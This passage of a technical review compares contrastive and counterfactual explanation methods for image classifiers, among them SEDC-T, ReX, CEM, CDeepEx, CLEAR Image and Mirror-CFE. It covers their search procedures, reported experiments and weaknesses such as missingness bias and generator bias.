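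SEDC-T adds a target class and changes the search in two ways. It expands the combination with the highest value of the target's score minus the predicted class's score, and it stops only when the classifier predicts the target class. It would return S if the target were the true class.

The choice of target can change the explanation even for a correct prediction. Vermeire and colleagues used a photograph of a man that the model labelled "military uniform". SEDC blurred the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck, which changed the label to "mask". With "suit" as the target, SEDC-T blurred the name tag, ribbons and buttons but not the neck. With "bow tie" as the target, it blurred the ribbons and a button but not the bow tie.

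They then tested SEDC-T on misclassified images. They ran MobileNet V2, a small image network, on 29,275 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and kept the errors with the five most common wrong labels for each class, which gave them 2,121 images. With the correct class as the target and a limit of 15 seconds on a laptop, SEDC-T found a set of parts whose removal corrected the label for 1,831 of them, or 86 percent. Rarer confusions might be harder to reverse, since the true class may score further below the predicted one.

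Some results suggest why the model made an error. When it labelled a beacon "missile", SEDC-T blurred clouds that looked like a missile's exhaust. For two revolvers labelled "pencil sharpener", it blurred the cylinder. The cylinder is a real part of a revolver, but on balance it favoured the wrong class. Vermeire and colleagues propose training the model on more photographs that focus on the cylinder, but they didn't test whether that would help.

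In 289 of the 290 failures, the search had narrowed the gap between the two classes when time ran out. Many failures involved photographs with two reasonable labels. For example, SEDC-T failed on 63 of the 122 pictures of a computer mouse that the model had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer", and all 63 showed both objects.

### Comparison with LIME, SHAP and occlusion

Vermeire and colleagues also compared SEDC with three ranking methods on 200 images, ten from each class. All four methods used the same segments. If SEDC's set had three segments, for example, they removed the top three segments ranked by each of the other methods and checked whether the label changed. They ran every method ten times on each image.

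| Measure | SEDC | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that changed the label | 100% | 29.1% | 44.8% | 35.5% |
| The same, for sets of two or more segments | 100% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 15.8% |
| Agreement between the ten runs | 100% | 61.1% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Mean seconds per explanation | 6.6 | 27.4 | 33.5 | 1.9 |

SEDC's 100 percent in the first row is guaranteed because SEDC returns a set only after the label has changed. The test also puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because it removes only as many segments as SEDC's set contains. Removing LIME's top three segments might leave the label unchanged even if removing its top four would change it. The results also depend on the images. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported 48.7 percent for LIME and 61.9 percent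 for SHAP on 100 photographs of cats.

The comparison used SEDC, not SEDC-T, so none of these differences comes from naming a competing class. The gap in the first two rows arises because SEDC searches for a set of segments that changes the label, while the other methods take the top segments from a ranking. Occlusion does especially badly with larger sets, which makes sense because it never tests segments together. LIME and SHAP are less stable and slower because they draw many random samples, not because they rank segments. Occlusion also ranks segments, yet it is as repeatable as SEDC and faster.

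Naming a class and returning a set are separate choices, so there are four combinations:

| | No competing class named | Competing class named |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking** | Occlusion or LIME on one class's score | Occlusion or LIME on the logit difference |
| **Set** | SEDC | SEDC-T |

One could isolate the effect of specifying a target class by running SEDC and SEDC-T on the same errors and counting how often removing the segments SEDC selects happens to change the prediction to the true class. The military uniform example shows that the two methods can give different results, but not how often they do.

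### A smaller set that the search misses

Best-first search is fast because it skips most combinations, but it sometimes skips the best one. Suppose a model labels a husky "wolf", with a wolf logit 1.5 higher than the husky logit. The ears add 0.6 to this difference, the muzzle 0.5 and the tail 0.5. Snow adds 2.0 if at least one of its two patches is visible. No other class has a logit close to these two.

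| Hidden segments | Wolf logit minus husky logit |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Ears | 0.9 |
| Muzzle, or tail | 1.0 |
| One patch of snow | 1.5 |
| Ears and muzzle, or ears and tail | 0.4 |
| Ears and one patch of snow | 0.9 |
| Muzzle and tail | 0.5 |
| Ears, muzzle and tail | −0.1 |
| Both patches of snow | −0.5 |

SEDC-T, using logits as its scores and "husky" as the target, starts with the ears because hiding them reduces the difference most. It then adds the muzzle and the tail, in either order. After 12 runs the label changes to "husky", and the search returns the ears, muzzle and tail. But hiding the two patches of snow would have been enough. The search never tries that pair, because hiding either patch alone has no effect.

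Checking for irreducibility wouldn't help, because the ears, muzzle and tail would pass the check even though they aren't the smallest set. Removing only some of them doesn't change the label. Someone reading this explanation would conclude that the model had misjudged the animal's body, and wouldn't learn about the snow. When there are only a few segments, testing every pair as a precaution takes little computation. In this example, it would take 15 runs, including those for the single segments.

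SEDC doesn't guarantee irreducibility either. Vermeire and colleagues checked 1,000 of its sets and found that 195 contained a smaller set that also changed the label. These subsets were 39 percent smaller on average. They consider the check optional because it can be slow, taking almost eight minutes for a set of 13 segments. The check is probably worth running when studying a single important error.

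### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A group of researchers around Hana Chockler at King's College London defines explanations using a theory of causation developed by Joseph Halpern and others. In this theory, the pixels are possible causes and the label is their effect. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe an explanation as having a sufficiency clause and a necessity clause. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, turn these into three kinds of pixel set:

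| Set | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | $C(S) = c$: the pixels keep the label when everything else is masked |
| Necessary | $C(D \setminus S) \neq c$: masking the pixels changes the label |
| Complete | Both conditions hold |

In each case the set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset meets the same condition. SEDC therefore searches for a necessary set, but one made of segments instead of pixels.

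In the earlier snow example, if either of the two patches alone is enough for the model to predict "wolf", each patch is a sufficient set, like the preservation mask, and only the pair is a necessary set, like the deletion mask. If the model needs both patches, the pair is sufficient and each patch is necessary. The complete set contains both patches in either case.

Kelly and Chockler also use the word "contrastive", which they introduce with the question "why did this happen, and not that?", but their formal definition doesn't specify an alternative class. They define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that could be changed to give any label other than *c*, and they use "contrastive" and "necessary" as synonyms in one of their captions. Explaining why the model chose *c* rather than a particular class *r* would require the necessary condition to be $C(D \setminus S)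 = r$, which is SEDC-T's stopping rule.

Finding exact minimal sets is computationally intractable, so the group's program, ReX, approximates them. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe the search:

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random, and run the classifier with every combination of them masked.
2. Score each rectangle's responsibility for the label, which is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient set that contains it. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1, and two that are needed together score 0.5 each.
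3. Cut the rectangles that preserved the label into four again. Continue until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
4. Repeat from 20 random starting cuts and average the results to rank every pixel.
5. Add pixels to a blank image in that order until the original label returns. These pixels are the approximate sufficient set.

To find a complete set, Kelly and Chockler add pixels to one image while masking the same pixels in the original. They stop when the first image has the original label and the masked one no longer does. They can also require a minimum level of confidence.

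Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by applying step 5 to every method's ranking. This is fairer than cutting each ranking off at a size chosen by a rival, because every ranking can continue until it succeeds. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that each method needed to recover the label on three networks:

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
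| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three and took about six seconds per image, including the final step. LIME took about four seconds and RISE about ten just to make their maps. All the tools ran with default settings, which may partly explain KernelSHAP's poor results.

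Small sufficient sets can be fragile. Kelly and Chockler found one that kept the label "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the whole photograph. In another photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from it changed the label to "eft", a young newt. When they required a complete set to match the original confidence, the large difference between the methods almost disappeared, with the set averaging about 53 percent of the image using ReX's ranking and 54 percent using LIME's.

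A sufficient set also contains no comparison with a competing class. The label that appears after masking a complete set can be more informative. In an image of a colobus monkey, the complete set covered the muzzle. With that set masked, the model predicted "guenon", another monkey, so it evidently relied on the muzzle to distinguish the two.

### When removal misleads

The new label isn't always so helpful. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a network wrongly labelled a photograph "ox", and masking the complete set changed the label to "moped", with a confidence of 0.13. SEDC changed another image's label from "warplane" to "hummingbird". Such a change shows that the original label depended on the hidden region, but it explains little about why the model assigned that label instead of the correct one. Setting the true class as the target rules out such results, although the search may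 then have to hide much more of the image or may fail.

The pixels used to fill the removed area can also change the predicted class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and ran the altered photographs through a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares more than anything in the photographs. Predicted labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed labels at about the same rate as removing random ones.

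The filling is a serious problem for methods that search for a changed label, because they stop at the first set of parts that works, even if it works only because of the filling. Blurring is less drastic than black squares. Vermeire and colleagues also tried several fillings on the chihuahua, and the set always included the nose, but that was one photograph. A simple check is to hide random sets of the same size with the same filling. If those change the label just as often, the set found by the search is weak evidence of what the classifier relies on.

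Vision transformers offer a better solution because they process an image as separate patches, which the user can leave out instead of painting over. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network usually kept its original label even with large parts of the image missing, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the original. Retraining a ResNet on partly masked images also helped, but then the explanation describes the retrained network rather than the one that made the error.

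Naming a target class doesn't prevent this problem if the filling favours that class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant areas changed the label to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. A search targeting "healthy" could therefore succeed without removing any of the tumour.

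To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If *q* is a class's share of the predictions on masked images and *p* is its share on intact ones, the bias is

$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a model predicts "healthy" for half of the intact scans and 80 percent of the masked ones. The bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or 0.19 with natural logarithms. A value of zero means masking hasn't changed the mix of predicted labels.

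Their remedy, MCal, applies a linear correction to the logits of masked images. They train the correction to give each masked image the same label as the intact one. It takes little compute and reduced the bias in their tests. But the training treats every changed label as a mistake, even when the mask really did hide the evidence, so MCal is a risky choice for a method that looks for changed labels.

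Removal also can't explain an error caused by something missing from the image. Suppose a tiger shark's stripes are in shadow and the model labels it "hammerhead". SEDC-T might still change the prediction to "tiger shark" by hiding the head, and the user would then blame the head instead of the missing stripes. Vermeire and colleagues found that no removal worked for one photograph of a computer mouse. The model predicted "fly" even when everything except the mouse was hidden.

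SEDC's developers restricted it to removal, arguing that anyone can get a picture classified as a zebra by adding one. This is a reasonable objection to adding whole objects, but removal does little to explain why a model overlooked a tumour. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, consider masking less informative for scans that a model labels negative. They instead inserted pixel values from scans that the model labelled positive, which changed the label of 85 percent of the negative brain scans while keeping the images close to the originals.

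## Adding or altering image content to reach the competing class

A classifier might label a photograph of a tiger shark "hammerhead" because the stripes are in shadow. Deleting parts of the photograph can't reveal this cause, so a method has to draw the stripes in and check whether the label changes.

Methods that add content to an image need a way to restrict the search to changes a person could recognise. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too faint for a person to notice that still alter the predicted label. A search for the smallest change that turns "hammerhead" into "tiger shark" may therefore produce faint speckle instead of stripes.

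### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Doctors often reason from symptoms that a patient doesn't have. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever. These symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but flu is the likely diagnosis because the patient has no chills or sputum.

Their Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) looks for both kinds of feature. A **pertinent positive** is a minimal set of features that produces the label by itself, much like Kelly and Chockler's sufficient sets. A **pertinent negative** is a minimal set of features that must stay absent, because adding them would change the label. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5.

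The digits are white on black, so adding means brightening pixels and removing means darkening them. To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for the addition δ to the image *x*<sub>0</sub> that minimises

$$a\,f(\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x_0+\delta - AE(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term pushes the model towards another label. With *c* as the predicted class and *S* as the model's scores, it uses

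$$f(\delta) = \max\Big\{S_c(x_0+\delta) - \max_{s\neq c} S_s(x_0+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

Suppose κ is 0 and the logits for a digit are 6 for "3", 4 for "5" and 1 for "8". Then *f* is 6 − 4 = 2. If adding a bar at the top changes the logits for "3" and "5" to 4.5 and 5, the difference is −0.5 and *f* reaches its minimum of 0. A bigger bar cannot reduce *f* further, and the next two terms penalise large additions, so the search favours a small bar.

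The last term penalises unrealistic images. *AE* is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on real digits reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so speckle makes this term large. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the term made the added strokes thicker and easier to recognise. For pertinent positives, CEM solves a similar problem, but it keeps part of the digit instead of adding to it, and the classifier must assign that part to the original class.

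Despite its name, CEM doesn't let the user choose the competing class. The formula for *f* compares the predicted class with whichever other class scores highest, so CEM accepts any new label, as SEDC does. In one of the researchers' tests, a network rated invoices as low, medium or high risk. For a medium-risk invoice, CEM reported what would have made it high risk, because that took a smaller change than making it low risk. This would not have helped someone who wanted to know why the invoice wasn't low risk. Requiring a particular class to score highest, as SEDC-T does, would fix this.

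### How CEM compared with LIME and LRP

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared CEM with LIME and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class's score backwards through the network. They judged the explanation images for handwritten digits by eye. LIME marked most of each digit as relevant because its superpixels were large. LRP highlighted finer detail, often the same strokes as CEM's pertinent positives. Neither method showed which missing strokes would have changed the label if added.

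LIME and LRP can give negative scores to parts of an image that count against the label, such as a stray curve on a 4. These parts differ from pertinent negatives, which are features missing from the image whose absence supports the label.

The invoice test involved people with relevant expertise. They looked at 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level, and said whether each explanation was suitable:

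| Method | Features present | Features absent |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | Not available |
| LIME | 86.6% | Not available |

For features that were present, CEM led LIME by fewer than two of the 45 invoices and LRP by less than one. The high rating for absent features is more interesting because the other methods have nothing comparable. But it shows that the experts found the explanations reasonable, not that the explanations match what the network computes.

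The researchers also report that, on all three of their datasets, every pertinent positive kept the original label and every pertinent negative changed it. Like SEDC's perfect score, this result mostly reflects the stopping rule.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful for similar classes. With classes as different as microwaves and aeroplanes, so many additions would change the class that a list of them would overwhelm the user.

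### Searching among images that a generator can draw

CEM edits pixels and penalises unrealistic results. Another approach is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This model, or generator, turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Small changes to the code usually produce small, natural-looking changes to the image, such as a slightly longer stroke or lighter hair.

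*xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) starts from the code that best reproduces the original image and adjusts it to lower the sum of two terms, one for the distance from the original image and one for the classifier's failure to give a chosen target label. The explanation is the first image to which the classifier gives the target label. The paper describes the method for classifiers with two classes.

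Their main test used photographs of celebrities and two networks that classified hair as black or blond. One network learned from all the black-haired and blond faces. The other learned only from black-haired men and blond women, so it could use gender as a shortcut. For each photograph, the researchers generated a version with the other hair label and used a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too:

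| Original photograph | Network trained on all faces | Network trained on the biased set |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All | 17.0% | 43.2% |

Gender changed far more often in the explanations for the biased network, as expected if they reflected what each network had learned. The biased network was still 92 percent accurate on the ordinary validation photographs, so accuracy alone was only a weak sign of the problem.

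### CDeepEx and the nearest tie

With more than two classes, a third class can interfere. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, address this by looking for the nearest image on which the predicted and competing classes tie and every other class scores lower. Their method works as follows:

1. Find a code *z*<sub>0</sub> whose generated image *G*(*z*<sub>0</sub>) closely matches the original image *I*. Some generators come with an encoder that supplies this code. Others need a search, which also penalises codes whose images get a different label from the original.
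2. Calculate the remaining difference, Δ = *I* − *G*(*z*<sub>0</sub>), and add it to every image generated from then on. This makes the starting image identical to the original.
3. Find the code closest to *z*<sub>0</sub> that produces the required tie.
4. Subtract the original image from the new one. Red marks what to add and blue marks what to remove.

Step 3 is a constrained optimisation problem. If *r* is the competing class and the probabilities are those for the image *G*(*z*) + Δ, it is

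$$\min_z \lVert z-z_0\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \log P_c = \log P_r \quad\text{and}\quad \log P_c - \log P_s \geq \varepsilon$$

for every other class *s*. The first condition is the same as a logit difference of zero. The second keeps every third class at least ε behind. The program solves a series of easier problems in which breaking a condition adds a penalty, and it raises the penalty when progress is too slow.

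The following made-up probabilities show why the second condition matters when someone asks why a digit is a 4 rather than a 9:

| Image | Probability of 4 | Probability of 9 | Probability of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Candidate A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Candidate B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

In both candidates, 4 and 9 are tied. If A is closer to the original, a search without the second condition will choose it, and the picture will mostly show how to turn a 4 into an 8.

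Feghahati and colleagues observed this when they compared CDeepEx with their own implementation of xGEMs, which lacked the conditions on third classes. On average, the two chosen classes reached equal probabilities under xGEMs, but a third class scored higher than both, and strokes from that class often appeared in the explanation.

The comparison is a little unfair to the original xGEMs, which continues until the classifier assigns the target label instead of stopping at a tie. The comparison still usefully tests the third-class conditions, because both methods used the same competing class and searched a generator's codes.

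### Turning LIME and Grad-CAM into contrastive methods

To compare CDeepEx with LIME, Grad-CAM and LRP, Feghahati and colleagues had to adapt those three methods. With each method, they made one map for the predicted class and another for the competing class, multiplied the competing map by a weight, and subtracted it from the predicted-class map. They tried 400 weights, from 0.005 to 2 in steps of 0.005. They applied each resulting map to the image as an edit and kept the map if the edit lowered the predicted class's probability and raised the competing class's. The final explanation was the average of the maps they kept.

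This procedure is simpler than it looks. If *M*<sub>c</sub> and *M*<sub>r</sub> are the two maps and *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub> are the weights that passed the test, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_c - w_jM_r\right) = M_c - \bar{w}M_r$$

where *w̄* is the average of those weights. So the procedure amounts to a single subtraction, and the test only determines its weight. For LIME, subtracting the unprocessed maps with a weight of 1 already gives the map of the score difference. Any other weight leaves some shared evidence in the map or subtracts too much.

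In the earlier husky photograph, the head added 2.5 to both logits, and the snow added 1.5 to the wolf logit alone. If only weights up to 0.5 passed the test, their average would be about 0.25. The head would then score 1.87 and the snow 1.5, so the "contrastive" map would still rank the shared evidence first.

The test for keeping a map also suits LIME poorly. A LIME score measures how much a superpixel matters to a class, not how much brighter or darker it should be, so a correct map could make a poor edit. Feghahati and colleagues acknowledge that these methods weren't designed for such questions, and say this was the best of several adaptations they tried. But they didn't test the simplest alternative, which is to run LIME directly on the logit difference.

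### What the digit comparison can establish

For the main comparison, the researchers trained a network that recognised 99 percent of test digits and asked why it had not predicted its second-ranked class. They show four examples and also include prediction difference analysis, the patch-filling method of Zintgraf and colleagues.

To explain why an image was classified as a 4 rather than a 9, CDeepEx closed the gap at the top of the digit. For a 5 rather than a 6, LIME also showed that a gap would have to close, but it marked many other changes. The researchers considered CDeepEx's explanation the only meaningful one for a 0 rather than a 6, and the only correct one for a 3 rather than an 8.

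This is weak evidence about errors, because the network had classified all four digits correctly and the researchers judged the pictures by eye. They looked for the strokes a person would use to tell the digits apart, and the network may rely on different ones.

It is also not a test of whether naming a competing class helps. The adapted version of LIME used the competing class too, so CDeepEx's advantage must come from something else:

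| Property | CDeepEx | Adapted LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the competing class | Yes | Yes |
| Can add strokes | Yes | No |
| Can make changes smaller than a superpixel | Yes | No |
| Uses a trained generator | Yes | No |
| Keeps third classes from winning | Yes | No |

The ability to add strokes probably matters most here. A 3 lacks the two left-hand curves of an 8, and LIME can't add them because it can only hide parts of the 3. To isolate the effect of naming a class, one could compare two runs of CDeepEx on the same errors, one with the true class as the competitor and one accepting any new class.

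### A planted square and a hair-colour model

In a further experiment with a known answer, Feghahati and colleagues added a small grey square to the top left corner of every 8 in the training set. The network clearly learned to rely on the square. It recognised only 5 percent of unaltered 8s, and when the researchers added the square to all the test images, it labelled 77 percent of the other digits "8".

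They then asked why the network hadn't labelled various digits "8". CDeepEx drew a square in the top left corner, which LIME, Grad-CAM and prediction difference analysis didn't reveal. This is better evidence than the four digits because the correct explanation is known. But the square was missing from the images, so the test favours methods that can add content.

The same network makes two kinds of error. It misclassifies an ordinary 8 because the square is missing, and finding that cause requires adding the square. It also labels a 3 with a square as "8". Here the cause is in the image, and covering the square should restore the right label, so occlusion or LIME has a fair chance of finding it. The researchers could have tested this on the many digits that the network misclassified because of the square, but they examined only the missing square.

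Their other main example was a network that sorted celebrity photographs into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men with 95 percent accuracy. When they asked why the network classified a woman as dark-haired rather than blonde, CDeepEx highlighted her eyes. Their version of xGEMs changed most of the face and made it look more masculine, although the question compared only the two classes of women.

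To check the result, Feghahati and colleagues edited the eyes directly. Lightening them raised the probability of "blonde", as CDeepEx had indicated, while xGEMs had suggested darkening them. They conclude that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. However, the effect they plot is small. The probability of "dark-haired woman" stayed above 0.9 and that of "blonde woman" below about 0.08. The test supports the direction of the effect, but not the claim that eye colour decided the label. Changing only the hair would have shown how much it mattered.

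### When the generator shapes the explanation

A generator can introduce changes that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier looks only at hair, and its score for "dark" exceeds its score for "blond" by 2 − *h*, where *h* is how much lighter the hair becomes. Most blond people in the generator's training photographs had light eyes, so the generator lightens the eyes by 0.8 units for every unit it lightens the hair. To reach a tie, it has to lighten the hair by 2, which lightens the eyes by 1.6. The explanation then shows a large change to the eyes, which have no effect on the label.

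The xGEMs results may include an effect like this. Even for the network trained on all faces, 45.5 percent of black-haired men changed apparent gender when they became blond. The network may have associated blond hair with women, but the generator may also have drawn blond men poorly. Feghahati and colleagues found too few blond men in the same photograph collection to include them as a class. The difference between the two networks is more trustworthy than either percentage alone, because the generator was the same for both.

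Feghahati and colleagues used the same idea to test for generator bias. They trained a digit network without any 8s, then gradually introduced them and saved the network when its accuracy on 8s reached 30, 60 and 99 percent. They used the same generator throughout to explain why each version didn't classify a digit as an 8. The explanations looked more like an 8 as accuracy improved.

Their other test explained the hair-colour network using a generator trained on a different collection of faces. The explanations again highlighted the eyes. But the faces in that collection were cropped to ovals, and a faint oval outline appeared in the explanations.

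These tests show that the explanations depend on the classifier, but the oval is direct evidence that the generator contributes to them too. A generator also can't reveal a cue it can't draw. For instance, one trained only on ordinary digits would be unlikely to produce a grey square in the corner, however strongly the classifier responded to it.

Users can check for unnecessary changes by copying each change into the original photograph on its own. In the made-up hair example, copying only the lighter eyes leaves "dark" ahead by 2, while copying only the lighter hair produces the tie.

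### CLEAR Image and replacement segments

CLEAR Image makes this kind of check systematically. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, argue that an altered image is an incomplete explanation because it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Their method combines a generated image with a regression similar to LIME's:

1. Generate a contrast image, which is a version of the original that belongs to the competing class. For a chest X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, the contrast image shows the same chest with healthy lungs.
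2. Divide both images into the same segments, based partly on where they differ.
3. Replace every combination of one to four segments in the original with the matching segments from the contrast image, and run the classifier each time. With 12 segments, this takes 793 runs.
4. Record the minimal combinations that change the label.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's probability from which segments are original and which are replacements. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

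CLEAR Image replaces part of an image with content from the competing class. In a chest X-ray, it might replace a patch of diseased lung with healthy lung, so the result helps explain why the X-ray was labelled diseased rather than healthy. LIME might instead replace the patch with grey, which tests it against an arbitrary colour. However, CLEAR Image can't separate the effect of removing diseased tissue from that of adding healthy tissue.

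The generator's changes needed checking. In one of the synthetic images that White and colleagues used for testing, four segments differed between the original and the contrast image, but two of them were irrelevant to the classifier. Of the remaining two, one mattered far more than the other.

Testing combinations of replacements was also important. In one X-ray, replacing either of two segments alone left the probability of disease unchanged, but replacing both lowered it to 0.43 and changed the label. SEDC's search can miss such pairs, as with the two patches of snow. Changing the label took one replacement in 17 percent of the X-rays and two, three or four in 78 percent. In the remaining 5 percent, no combination of up to four worked.

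Unlike LIME's straight-line model, the logistic regression can represent cases in which either of two segments is enough for a high probability. For another X-ray, the equation gave −4.9 when healthy tissue replaced every segment, a probability of about 0.01. Restoring one diseased segment added 11.7, which brought the total to 6.8 and the probability to 0.999. Restoring a different segment instead also raised the probability above 0.99.

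### What the 27 percent measures

White and colleagues report that CLEAR Image outperformed methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM by an average of 27 percent on the X-rays. This figure measures agreement with the diseased regions a doctor had marked, not faithfulness.

The researchers divided each X-ray into 49 squares and checked them from most to least important according to the map. A square counted as a hit if it contained a region the doctor had marked, and as a miss otherwise. They stopped when every region had at least one hit. The score was the number of hits divided by the number of squares checked. For example, if there are two regions and the results are hit, miss, miss, hit, the score is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

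If a classifier relied on something the doctor didn't mark, such as a tube or a text label, a faithful map would score badly. CLEAR Image may also have had an advantage because the researchers confined its changes to the lungs, which ruled out many possible misses. LIME and Grad-CAM apparently had no such restriction.

White and colleagues measure what they call fidelity, but only for CLEAR Image. For each combination that changes the label, the fidelity error is the gap between the probability the regression predicts and the one the classifier gives. For the X-ray with two replaced segments, the regression predicted 0.44 and the classifier gave 0.43, so the error was 0.01. They say the other methods don't report fidelity. But LIME also fits a regression, so White and colleagues could have calculated a similar error for it. Grad-CAM doesn't predict probabilities, so it would need a different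 test.

The study provides little evidence about errors or about naming a competing class. The classifier had only two classes, so a map of one class's probability already showed the comparison with the other. The classifier was also 98.8 percent accurate on the validation images, so it probably misclassified very few of the 95 X-rays in the test.

CLEAR Image's main practical drawback is that it needs a contrast image that lines up with the original. A generator can produce one, but generators are hard to train when data is scarce. For brain scans, which researchers routinely align to a standard shape, White and colleagues suggest using a real scan from the competing class instead.

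### Mirror-CFE and the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Looking in the Mirror* that methods such as xGEMs take their codes from a separate network, which may organise images differently from the classifier. Their method, Mirror-CFE, tries to reduce the role of an outside generator by using the classifier's own features, the list of numbers *z* from which its final layer calculates the logits.

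In this space, the boundary between two classes is flat, and Mirror-CFE treats it as a mirror. If $W_r - W_c$ is the difference between the final layer's weights for the competing and predicted classes, the method moves the features straight towards the boundary:

$$z(k) = z + 2k\,\frac{S_c - S_r}{\lVert W_r-W_c\rVert^2}\,(W_r-W_c)$$

The logit difference at each step is (1 − 2*k*) times its original value. If "wolf" leads "husky" by 0.5 at the start, the two tie at *k* = 0.5, and "husky" leads by 0.5 at *k* = 1. A second network turns the features at each step into a picture, so the user can watch the wolf gradually become a husky.

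Third classes complicate this too. For classifiers with many classes, Chowdhury and colleagues look for features that swap the two classes' logits and leave the others unchanged. The competing class then has the highest logit at *k* = 1, but a third class can have the highest at smaller values of *k*. Suppose the logits are 5 for the predicted class, 1 for the competing class and 4 for a third class. At *k* = 0.5, they are 3, 3 and 4, so the third class has the highest. The competing class doesn't have the highest logit until *k* passes 0.75.

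The researchers compared Mirror-CFE with several other methods on pairs of similar digits and similar clothes. The other methods included REVISE, which searches a generator's codes as xGEMs does; C3LT, a newer generator-based method; and PGD, a standard way to create adversarial examples. The researchers measured how often the classifier gave the altered image the target label, both before and after a slight blur, which should remove faint adversarial changes.

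| Method | Digits | Digits after blur | Clothes | Clothes after blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| REVISE | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| PGD | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| C3LT | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CEM's low scores seem to contradict its perfect record in the original paper. This may be partly because this test required a particular class, whereas CEM was designed to accept any new one.

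The blur test does not reliably detect adversarial changes. PGD is an adversarial attack, yet its images kept the target label 88 percent of the time on clothes. Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of their example clothing images just past the boundary as adversarial, but Mirror-CFE scored 0.99 on this test. Recognisable changes, such as new sleeves on a T-shirt, are better evidence that the method has found something a person can use.

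Mirror-CFE also doesn't eliminate generator bias. The generator still has to learn what realistic images look like, and it can add details of its own. Using the classifier's features makes the target of the change more faithful to the classifier, but not necessarily every detail in the generated image.

### Errors caused by missing or misleading content

Chowdhury and colleagues apply Mirror-CFE to misclassified images, starting from the predicted class and using the true class as the target. In one example, the classifier had read a handwritten 4 as a 9. As the features moved towards "4", the top of the digit bent upwards and the classifier's confidence in "4" rose sharply. In another example, the classifier had labelled a checked coat "shirt". Mirror-CFE removed the checked pattern, which many shirts in the training set had.

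Deletion could also have handled the coat, because the misleading pattern was in the picture, but the 4 needed a change of shape. However, the sharp rise came at a *k* of nearly 0.8, well past the point where two classes should tie, so the bend may explain the classifier's confidence in "4" better than it explains the original mistake.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the methods they compared can't be used this way, but CDeepEx can also take the true class as its competitor, and SEDC-T had already corrected many misclassified photographs by deletion. They give individual examples of Mirror-CFE's explanations of errors but don't report how often these explanations are correct.

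Most of these experiments used small, simple images. Feghahati and colleagues avoided ImageNet because turning a chair into a dog means replacing the whole picture. This is less of a problem for similar classes, which newer generators can handle. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. The classifier guides those steps, but only through a limited number of its internal pattern detectors, so that users can see which features have changed.

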